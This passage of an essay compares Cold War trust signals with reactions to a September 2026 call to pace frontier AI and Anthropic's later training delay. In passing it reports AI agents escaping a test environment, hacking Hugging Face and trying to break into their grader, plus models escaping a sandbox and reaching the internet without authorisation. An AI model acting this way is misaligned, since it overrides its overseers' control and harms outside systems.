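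An observer could have judged Gorbachev's intentions better by looking for acts that saved no money. The 1988 proposals for competitive elections and free speech put the Communist Party's rule at risk. Gates had written that the party would certainly keep its monopoly of power, so the proposals should have counted against his interpretation. He might have replied that some Soviet leaders thought a modern economy required looser political control, so even these reforms could have an economic purpose. A later collection of documents concluded that Gates had read Gorbachev "almost completely wrong".

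Soviet economic weakness may explain why Gorbachev made concessions, but not why Reagan believed him. The American defence establishment thought at the time that Soviet military power was growing, and the intelligence analysts who gave the most weight to Soviet economic trouble were among the least reassured.

Personal trust is the third possible explanation. Reagan and Weinberger had both been hard-liners in the first term. Reagan then met Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend, while Weinberger had much less contact with Soviet leaders. Shultz likewise trusted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who told him privately in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. But Reagan still considered Soviet intentions expansionist after two summits, so meeting Gorbachev was not enough by itself to change his view. Yarhi-Milo concludes that the meetings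 gave Reagan a context in which the costly acts became convincing.

That seems the best account of Reagan, though some of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews given after the Cold War had ended well, when people had reason to remember the friendship fondly. In a book on the summits presented by the National Security Archive (2017), Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton also argue that the meetings greatly reduced each side's sense of threat. However, the trust did not pass to Bush. A signaller who relies on a personal relationship may have to rebuild trust when the other side changes leaders.

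The archives also show that in November 1988, unknown to Washington, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that the country spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did. He was arguing for cuts, and he warned that if they published this, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell." An American who discovered the concealment would probably have taken it as proof of bad faith, but Gorbachev feared that the truth would make a sincere policy look insincere.

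### When suspicion was right

British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. He relied largely on what Germans were saying and writing, and urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". These statements committed the speakers to nothing, but they were informative because an opportunist gains by sounding peaceful and usually loses by sounding aggressive.

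In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Versailles treaty had demilitarised. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, took this as a sign that Germany would not respect its commitments, but Neville Chamberlain, then a cabinet minister, did not. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Chamberlain, by then prime minister, still thought Hitler only wanted to unite Germans. That autumn Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Lord Halifax, who had succeeded Eden, objected that Hitler was dictating terms as though he had won a war. Chamberlain, who had just met Hitler, thought him "a man who could be relied upon". Some cabinet members doubted this, pointing to the promises Hitler had already broken.

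Britain and France gave way at Munich, and in March 1939 Hitler occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands. Chamberlain told the cabinet that he could no longer rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. Hitler had used British concessions to gain an advantage, as the deterrence reading predicts, and had obtained them with promises that required no sacrifice from him.

In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would not believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany abandoned the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Hitler did not renounce that agreement until April 1939, after his troops had entered Prague. Henderson's test relied on a promise that Hitler could keep while he expanded on land. A competitor that judges an AI company only by whether it publishes its safety reports on time could make the same error.

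Military intelligence was not much better. In April 1938 the Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and assumed it would not fight until it was ready. Britain's military attaché in Berlin came closer that November, predicting a war in the autumn of 1939.

Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their personal impressions of the other leader, and only Reagan was right. Suspicion from the start was no more reliable, since Vansittart was right about Hitler but Weinberger was wrong about Gorbachev. In both cases, a better guide was whether the other leader had kept his word. Hitler had broken commitments well before Munich, while Gorbachev promised to withdraw his troops from Afghanistan and did. Two cases chosen with hindsight cannot establish a rule, but they are consistent with the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, in which a record of kept promises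 made assurances more credible.

### A board game as a military signal

Governments have also drawn conclusions from acts that nobody meant as signals to them. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought two years earlier. Chinese military researchers saw such companies as an extension of American state power, according to Patell and Guest, who draw on Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University.

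Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method to measure AlphaGo's effect on them. The method combines comparable data series that AlphaGo did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it, then compares that estimate with what did happen. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the People's Liberation Army's publications on military AI, and called it a "Sputnik moment" for China. A close reading of the texts confirmed that Chinese military researchers used DeepMind's abilities to judge American power in AI.

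Kania (2017) reached a compatible conclusion eight years earlier in *AlphaGo and Beyond*. She reported that the Chinese military, which usually learns from other countries' wars, had held high-level seminars on the AlphaGo match. Its strategists concluded that AI could help commanders make decisions, and some expected that machine-speed combat would eventually be too fast for people.

Kania's account suggests that the officers learned mostly about future warfare and much less about Washington's intentions. Publication counts show what interested military researchers, but not whether they had become more afraid or whether their government spent more. The American military was also publicly promoting its own plans for AI and autonomous weapons at the time, so a statistical comparison can't easily isolate the effect of a Go match.

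American officials treat Chinese companies similarly. Asia Times reported that the Pentagon had listed Alibaba and Baidu among companies that support China's military. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, describes the Communist Party as erasing the boundaries between state, military and private sector. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives this view some basis. The Chinese view of American companies has also become more accurate since 2016. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million.

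### Missiles and models

Cold War governments could count much of what they feared. Yarhi-Milo quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who explains that armies are hard to hide because they live in garrisons, train in the open and come in large numbers. The 1987 missile treaty eliminated a class of weapons, and tanks leaving Hungary were visible on the road. An AI company that withdraws a model still has the weights and can bring the model back at any time. If it has published the weights, as many Chinese developers do, it cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy.

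This difference would matter less to leaders than to their intelligence services, if both behave as they did in Yarhi-Milo's cases. Reagan cared most about Afghanistan and political reform, which he could assess without counting missiles. An intelligence service that cannot count models would probably infer intentions from what it can count, such as chips, data centres and test scores. It might then overlook a real change in a rival's safety practices because the number of chips had not fallen.

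Ownership is a more serious difference. Gorbachev could order half a million soldiers out of the army, although he had to work around his own generals, and resentment in the armed forces contributed to the attempted coup against him in August 1991. No AI company can make its competitors pause, and a president needs legal authority to withdraw a private company's model. A foreign government that treats all American companies as arms of the state might see one company pause while another releases a stronger model, and conclude that the pause was deceptive.

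Gorbachev was also giving up forces that his country could not afford. The leader of an AI race would be giving up a growing advantage, and would have to convince others that it would stay restrained once it was much stronger. Patell and Guest's closest precedent is the United States, which at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. That restraint was easier to demonstrate than restraint in AI would be, because experts can often tell from the number and accuracy of a country's missiles whether it could destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike. There is not yet a way for them to examine a general-purpose AI model and determine what its owner will be unable to do with it.

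Finally, Gorbachev had time to earn American trust. Reagan took about three years to change his mind, and American intelligence estimates took four to change. AI developers now replace their best models within months, so a government that took as long to trust a rival's restraint would be judging systems several generations out of date.

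## Public statements: how the September 2026 call to slow down was received

Historians can read what Reagan's and Chamberlain's advisers told one another, but the equivalent papers on AI are still secret. For now the main evidence is what governments and companies say in public, and an unusual amount of it concerns a single essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Within a week, rival chief executives, the American president, China's Foreign Ministry and critics in both countries had responded. Because they were all responding to the same proposal, the differences between their replies must partly reflect differences among the respondents.

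### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

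The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He thought researchers could learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

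His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was already committing to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify compliance. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver for the second step, so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

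Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He asked that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling, on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

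From an American point of view, the two halves of Amodei's proposal fit together. If China is far enough behind, American companies can slow down without being overtaken, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." On CBS News the next day, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. From a Chinese point of view, the same plan makes American restraint depend on China falling further behind, so the United States resembles the state Jervis described, which wants only security but can feel secure only when everyone else is insecure.

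### Competitors who agreed

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) contains his full post. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also indicated support.

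These people had the most to lose if Amodei was trying to trick his competitors into slowing down, so their agreement is some evidence that they did not think he was. The evidence isn't strong, because agreeing in a post required almost no sacrifice and neither Musk nor Altman said he would slow down if others did not. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. Common standards and permission to coordinate might also benefit all the leading companies at the expense of smaller ones, in which case opportunists would have welcomed the plan too.

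Altman had also largely reached Amodei's conclusion before the essay appeared. He wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist had recently said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, and that in July 1,134 employees of AI labs had urged the government, in an open letter, to develop ways of pacing AI. Altman probably learned little about the danger from the essay, though he may have learned that Amodei was willing to speak first.

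### Washington

President Trump had also made up his mind before the essay appeared on 12 September. Two days earlier, he dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. People were already discussing that idea because Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, had resigned on 8 September with a warning that drew 172 million views on X. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account of the week with that resignation. Much of what officials said after the essay may therefore have been a response to Coxon as much as to Amodei.

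On 13 September reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him about slowing down. He said "We can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. (The Straits Times dates these remarks to the 14th.) On 14 September he wrote that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings "a hoax". Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the leading AI firms their chips.

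Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, had said almost the opposite the day before. He thought the call looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that shut out newer ones. If Trump is right that regulation would ruin these companies, then asking for it is a fairly convincing sign that they are frightened, since opportunists would be unlikely to risk it. But opportunists would also ask for regulation if it protected them from newer competitors, as Sacks thought it would. Both men rejected the call even though they disagreed about whether regulation would hurt the companies, which suggests that neither rejected it for that reason.

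Sacks suggested another motive for the call, saying that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a serious cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism, but it makes the call more believable, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a selfish reason to be careful, and selfish reasons are often more reliable than noble ones. He also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. That would be a good answer if a company could pause alone without much disadvantage, but in a trust dilemma it can't.

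Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had asked for pacing, not a moratorium. He wanted the waiver because competition law discourages companies from talking to each other, which makes it hard for them to regulate themselves together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026) relays both men's remarks from Reuters reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In the remarks as relayed, neither man said what he thought Amodei's motives were.

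### Which Chinese ministry replied

China's Foreign Ministry replied to Amodei's essay, but its Commerce Ministry probably did not. At a press briefing on 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he said "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interest, and that all parties should jointly promote open and inclusive AI development.

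On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, three days before the essay appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusation "another proof" of America's pursuit of "technological hegemony".

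Stan's article of 14 September says the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" of the same thing and treated a chief executive's blog post like White House policy. The wording is so close to the ministry's earlier statement that the article probably attaches that statement to the wrong event, though the ministry may have issued a second one. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, treats the two events separately. If Stan is mistaken, the best evidence that a Chinese ministry confused Anthropic with the American government in this case is gone.

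American outlets also disagreed about what Guo had rejected. Scribner, writing for Axios, reported that the Foreign Ministry had criticised calls to slow AI development, while the Associated Press reported that it had hit back at a call to curb China. Guo's statement was vague enough to support either report, but it did not include a refusal to slow down. An American official who read only Axios could have concluded that China would race whatever the United States did. The Associated Press report suggests that China objected to being held back by others, as both a security-seeker and an opportunist would.

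### What the Global Times made of it

The harshest Chinese reply came from *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, in an editorial of 13 September. It said Amodei's essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) carries a Reuters summary in English. The fullest text is a Chinese repost, Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title accuses America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script. The provisions it lists are the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and measures to prevent the theft of model weights. According to the editorial, Amodei wanted to choke China's supply first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards.

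That description is hostile but not unfair. The same editorial accepts that fast progress in AI has brought a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem for all of humanity. So the newspaper rejected Amodei as the person to act on the risk, but not his account of it.

Over the following days, *Global Times* interviewed analysts who explained the motive for the call in several ways. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both cooperation from China and restrictions on China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, threaten Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company whose technology seems likely to decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and its influence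 over policy.

Qi's article of 16 September went further and treated Amodei's call and Johnson's refusal as two versions of the same policy of containment. This reading is partly supported by the fact that Amodei, Johnson and Bessent had all said openly that they wanted America to stay ahead. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both show hostility, no American statement could count as evidence against that hostility. Gates had protected his view of Gorbachev in the same way, by explaining the concessions before they happened.

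The analysts did not fully adopt the deterrence reading. Qi's article attributes the American position to anxiety about China catching up, and cites a Stanford estimate that the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed to 2.7%. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought that Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others. They described an America that is both frightened and greedy, the kind of rival Glaser thought Jervis's two models had missed.

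Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September, made the best argument by comparing Amodei's words with Anthropic's conduct. The company had agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from Lambda and $45 billion from Nscale, spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and pay Musk's SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. It was also preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and the essay appeared the day after those plans became public. *The Wall Street Journal* had noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

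In September the essay did not do very well on the test that signalling theory recommends. The contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because a company can buy computing power to serve customers while it trains new models more slowly. The timing doesn't settle much either, because the essay also came four days after Coxon's resignation. The more serious criticism is that, apart from the promise about evaluators, Amodei had offered only to do what others would do too. Ma predicted that "No company will actually slow down." Unlike most of the claims about motive, this prediction could be proved false, and Anthropic's delay in November was the first real test of it.

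### Chinese readers who shared the fear

None of the Chinese analysts quoted in *Global Times* took Amodei's call as sincere, though Liu Shaoshan said that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously. These quotes are weak evidence about Chinese opinion because a state newspaper chose the analysts, who mostly work in research institutes, universities and telecoms, not at the companies that would have to slow down. Chinese researchers who believed Amodei may also not have wanted to say so publicly that week.

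One exception to the official tone was a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In the 13 September post, described in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he wrote that AI would probably match his skill at writing kernels, a specialised kind of software, within a year. He kept working because he expected other companies to build such models even if he did nothing. When everyone was so fixated on destroying themselves, he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was mourning his career, not discussing human extinction, but he was still racing because he expected others to race.

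However, he did not trust Anthropic. He thought the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, did not believe Anthropic or OpenAI would make it so, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. The passages Zhang translates do not mention Amodei's essay, so they don't show what he thought of it. They do show that a person can regret the race and still see the company asking for a slowdown as the greatest danger in it. A promise that Anthropic will train its models carefully does not address the concern of someone like him, who worries about who will own them.

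### Critics at home

Some American critics also judged the danger separately from the person warning about it. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected to letting the industry police itself, led by a company that was telling investors it could reach a market worth $30 trillion.

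Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But he found the claim that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" more asserted than demonstrated, since it was unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He asked how China would react if America got the overwhelming lead that Amodei wanted. A security dilemma raises this question, but few of the American replies addressed it. He also saw a contradiction in assuming that the United States would control AI that is powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant and might escape human control.

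In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) more bluntly accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. He noted that Amodei had told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". So the complaint about containment did not come only from people the Chinese state employs or publishes.

### What best explains the hostile replies

The table sets out what each reader thought the motive was, which part of the proposal they singled out, and what they wanted done.

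| Reader (September 2026) | Supposed motive | What they singled out | Response they urged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 12th | Not stated | Nothing specific | None |
| Altman, 12th | Not stated, but he shared the concern | Embedded evaluators | Match Anthropic's pledge |
| Trump, 13th and 14th | Pretence; a "hoax" | Warnings of disaster, and regulation | Keep the lead over China |
| Sacks, 13th | Regulatory capture and fear of lawsuits | The request for joint action | Let worried companies slow down by themselves |
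| Johnson, 15th | Not stated | A "moratorium", which Amodei had not proposed | Self-regulation |
| Bessent, mid-September | Not stated | Nothing specific | Hold labs accountable and stay ahead |
| Guo, Foreign Ministry, 14th | Not stated directly; "fear-mongering" | Nothing specific | Develop AI jointly and openly |
| *Global Times* editorial, 13th | Containing China | Chips, distillation, stolen weights | Include China in governance |
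| Qi, 16th | Protecting a shrinking lead | Chips, distillation | Coordinate among major economies |
| Global Times, 18th | Market dominance | Chips, "grave danger", outside audits | Keep AI open |
| Karpf, 17th | Possibly sincere | Self-regulation | Do not let Amodei set the pace |
| Bauschard, 13th | Not stated | "Grave danger" | Keep enough strength to deter |

The chip request explains much of the Chinese press reaction, since *Global Times* returned to it in every article. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could mean while Washington was restricting its computing power. The request cannot explain why Trump and Sacks were hostile, because they did not complain about it, but it did not win them over either. Although Amodei had asked for measures to keep America ahead, Trump still said the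 campaign for caution pleased only China.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a better candidate for explaining why readers disagreed about the call, since readers in both countries cited it. But it cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because it was visible to everybody, friendly or hostile. Altman and Musk, who compete with Anthropic, endorsed the call, though they may have expected to share in the benefits.

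The pattern of reactions best fits what readers already thought. A *Global Times* editorial of 22 July, *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), had attributed American chip controls to a "technological Cold War mentality". On 9 September the Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of tying the interests of individual companies to national security, which is close to what Liu Shaoshan said about Amodei four days later. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry also complained that some American AI companies impose sweeping geographical limits on who may use their products. Trump had dismissed the warnings on 10 September. OpenAI, which was friendly to the call, had been discussing a slowdown for weeks.

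An invented example shows how the chip request could affect readers with different prior beliefs. Suppose that half of sincere senders and 90% of opportunists would attach a chip request to a call for restraint. After seeing the request, a reader who began by thinking Amodei 80% likely to be sincere should drop to about 69%, and one who began at 20% should drop to about 12%. The first reader is still above the 2/3 threshold from the earlier examples, and the second was already well below it. If the real numbers are similar, removing the chip request would have changed few minds in Beijing that September.

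Chinese officials had lived with American chip controls for years and had reasons to expect more, so readers with a strong prior view were not necessarily biased. The effect of that view is also hard to separate from the effect of the chip request when the only case is an essay that contained the request. Altman's post did not mention chips, and *Global Times* treated his motives much as it treated Amodei's, but he was endorsing Amodei's essay. Chinese coverage of the employees' letter in July would be a better comparison, if that letter made no demands about China.

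Hostile readers said little about Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, although it was the only unilateral commitment in the essay. Liu Dian of Fudan University did discuss outside audits in the *Global Times* article of 18 September, but as an expense that large companies could absorb and smaller ones could not.

### Speaking before a summit

Some of these statements may not reflect how the speakers interpreted the call. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 24 September with AI on the agenda, and both governments had reasons to take public positions before then. At the end of August, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had attacked Anthropic and demanded proof, before any substantive discussion, that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure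 and audit rules.

Two weeks later an American company volunteered for a form of outside inspection. One firm's promise fell well short of the demand for a rule covering all of them, but someone interested only in the content might have welcomed it as a start. The Chinese replies did not welcome it, perhaps as a negotiating tactic to get a bigger concession, or perhaps because the writers were convinced that Anthropic was hostile. The Commerce Ministry's statement of 9 September is similarly ambiguous, since it offered "constructive and professional discussions" while threatening "resolute countermeasures". Chinese officials could have privately thought better of Amodei's call than their newspapers did.

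Trump also had a domestic audience. Garekar notes that midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and that public opinion was turning against AI and data centres. The Trump administration's conduct was less dismissive than his language. In June it had banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. A Chinese analyst who took "hoax" as a description of American policy could not have explained that ban. Reuters reported in the same week as these statements that the two governments were planning talks on the risks of frontier AI, which would have puzzled an American who took "Cold War playbook" as Beijing's settled position.

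## Company actions: how delays, withheld models and outside inspection were read

In September 2026, the analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down. At the time, Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators but had otherwise offered to act only if its competitors did the same. On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic was taking whether or not anyone joined it, so rivals could judge its actions as well as an essay.

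### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wants to use the time to protect its model weights better and to align its models more reliably. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

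Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens in recent months. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that they include several of the company's most senior capability leads.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic is pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start this wait at 60 to 90 days and let a regulator lengthen it.

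| Measure | Kind of cost | What softens it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Installment, which Anthropic can stop paying | Smaller-scale research continues | Almost nothing |
| Over 100 staff moved | Installment, reversible | Safer models are also better products | What staff choose to tell |
| General release paused | Installment, in lost sales | Current models stay on sale | Whether a new model appears |
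| 14-day wait | Installment, due again with each new model | Safety and security teams can use the model at once | Nothing |

All four measures are mainly installment costs, the one kind for which Quek found no clear gain in credibility even when the cost was high. Announcing them so publicly also tied Anthropic's hands, but only a little, since Parekh notes that Amodei called them experiments and not permanent commitments. The release pause is the easiest measure to check, but it does the least to slow a race because Anthropic can keep using an unreleased model inside the company. Rojas does mention, however, that Anthropic restricted internal use of one frontier model until it had tested it further.

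### How expensive the delay was

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model implies the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

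Both men could be right. Anthropic's next model will probably arrive weeks late, which matters to customers choosing between companies. But the date at which AI becomes dangerous depends on research as a whole, and Anthropic has continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". In Lifland's model, dangerous AI is delayed by only about a twentieth of the six weeks.

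The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, from a model that relies on a guess about how fast AI will speed up its own development.

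A competitor watching the market could see a real sacrifice in the delay, while a government worried about superintelligence could see almost none. The low estimate also makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity, because an opportunist that expected to lose three days would be nearly as willing to accept the delay as a frightened company would.

Investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news, and Reuters figures quoted by Parekh show a rise of about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. This is limited evidence that investors welcomed the delay. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so they must already have recovered by about a tenth before Amodei published his essay, and the essay also contained a plan for regulation that some investors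 may have liked for other reasons. Still, if the market does reward caution, the delay is more like the executive's example of a delay that wins customers than the one that loses sales.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after a stock market flotation that raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Announcing it before the sale would have put some of that money at risk, making the delay a far more expensive signal. But Amodei cannot have meant the delay to help sell shares that the company had already sold. *Global Times* had suspected roughly that motive behind his September essay.

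### How critics and competitors read it

Commenters under StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether Anthropic had changed its plans. Archimedes wondered whether it had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and a planned gap looks the same from outside as a sacrifice. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside would expose a fake. That offers some protection, because Anthropic's staff have readily spoken up this year, but it depends on staff agreeing about what counts as fake.

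A third, RogerDearnaley, thought the measures plainly costly and defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then makes the world more dangerous. A security-seeker in a trust dilemma would reason this way, but so would a company that merely had a high opinion of itself, so the argument explains Anthropic's behaviour without showing which kind of company it is. RogerDearnaley also suspects that Anthropic worries less about Chinese competitors now that American companies have made distillation harder. If he is right, the delay is partly evidence about the size of Anthropic's lead.

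Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the strategy behind the measures. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it. For example, when a recruit joins because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become interested in the practice. Amodei admits a tension, since Anthropic influences competitors most when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore invites competitors into two races at once, one of them to superintelligence. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice to please Anthropic, which gives the other company an exaggerated idea of the practice's importance.

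The recruiting mechanism does not depend on trust. A chief executive who thinks Amodei is a fraud may still copy his company's use of evaluators to hire good engineers. This makes recruiting a promising way to spread safety practices but a poor way to learn about intentions, because opportunists will copy the practices too. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. Forced actions do not signal its intentions.

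Lifland was friendlier but wanted much more. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. In effect, the pause would test whether the spiral or the deterrence reading of China is correct. But China would have to notice the pause, and a delay worth three days by his own figures is unlikely to test any rival's intentions.

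OpenAI responded the same day with its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's, and may have felt that OpenAI had already had one. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a delay in September after a model accessed the internet without authorisation, which may have been a separate pause.

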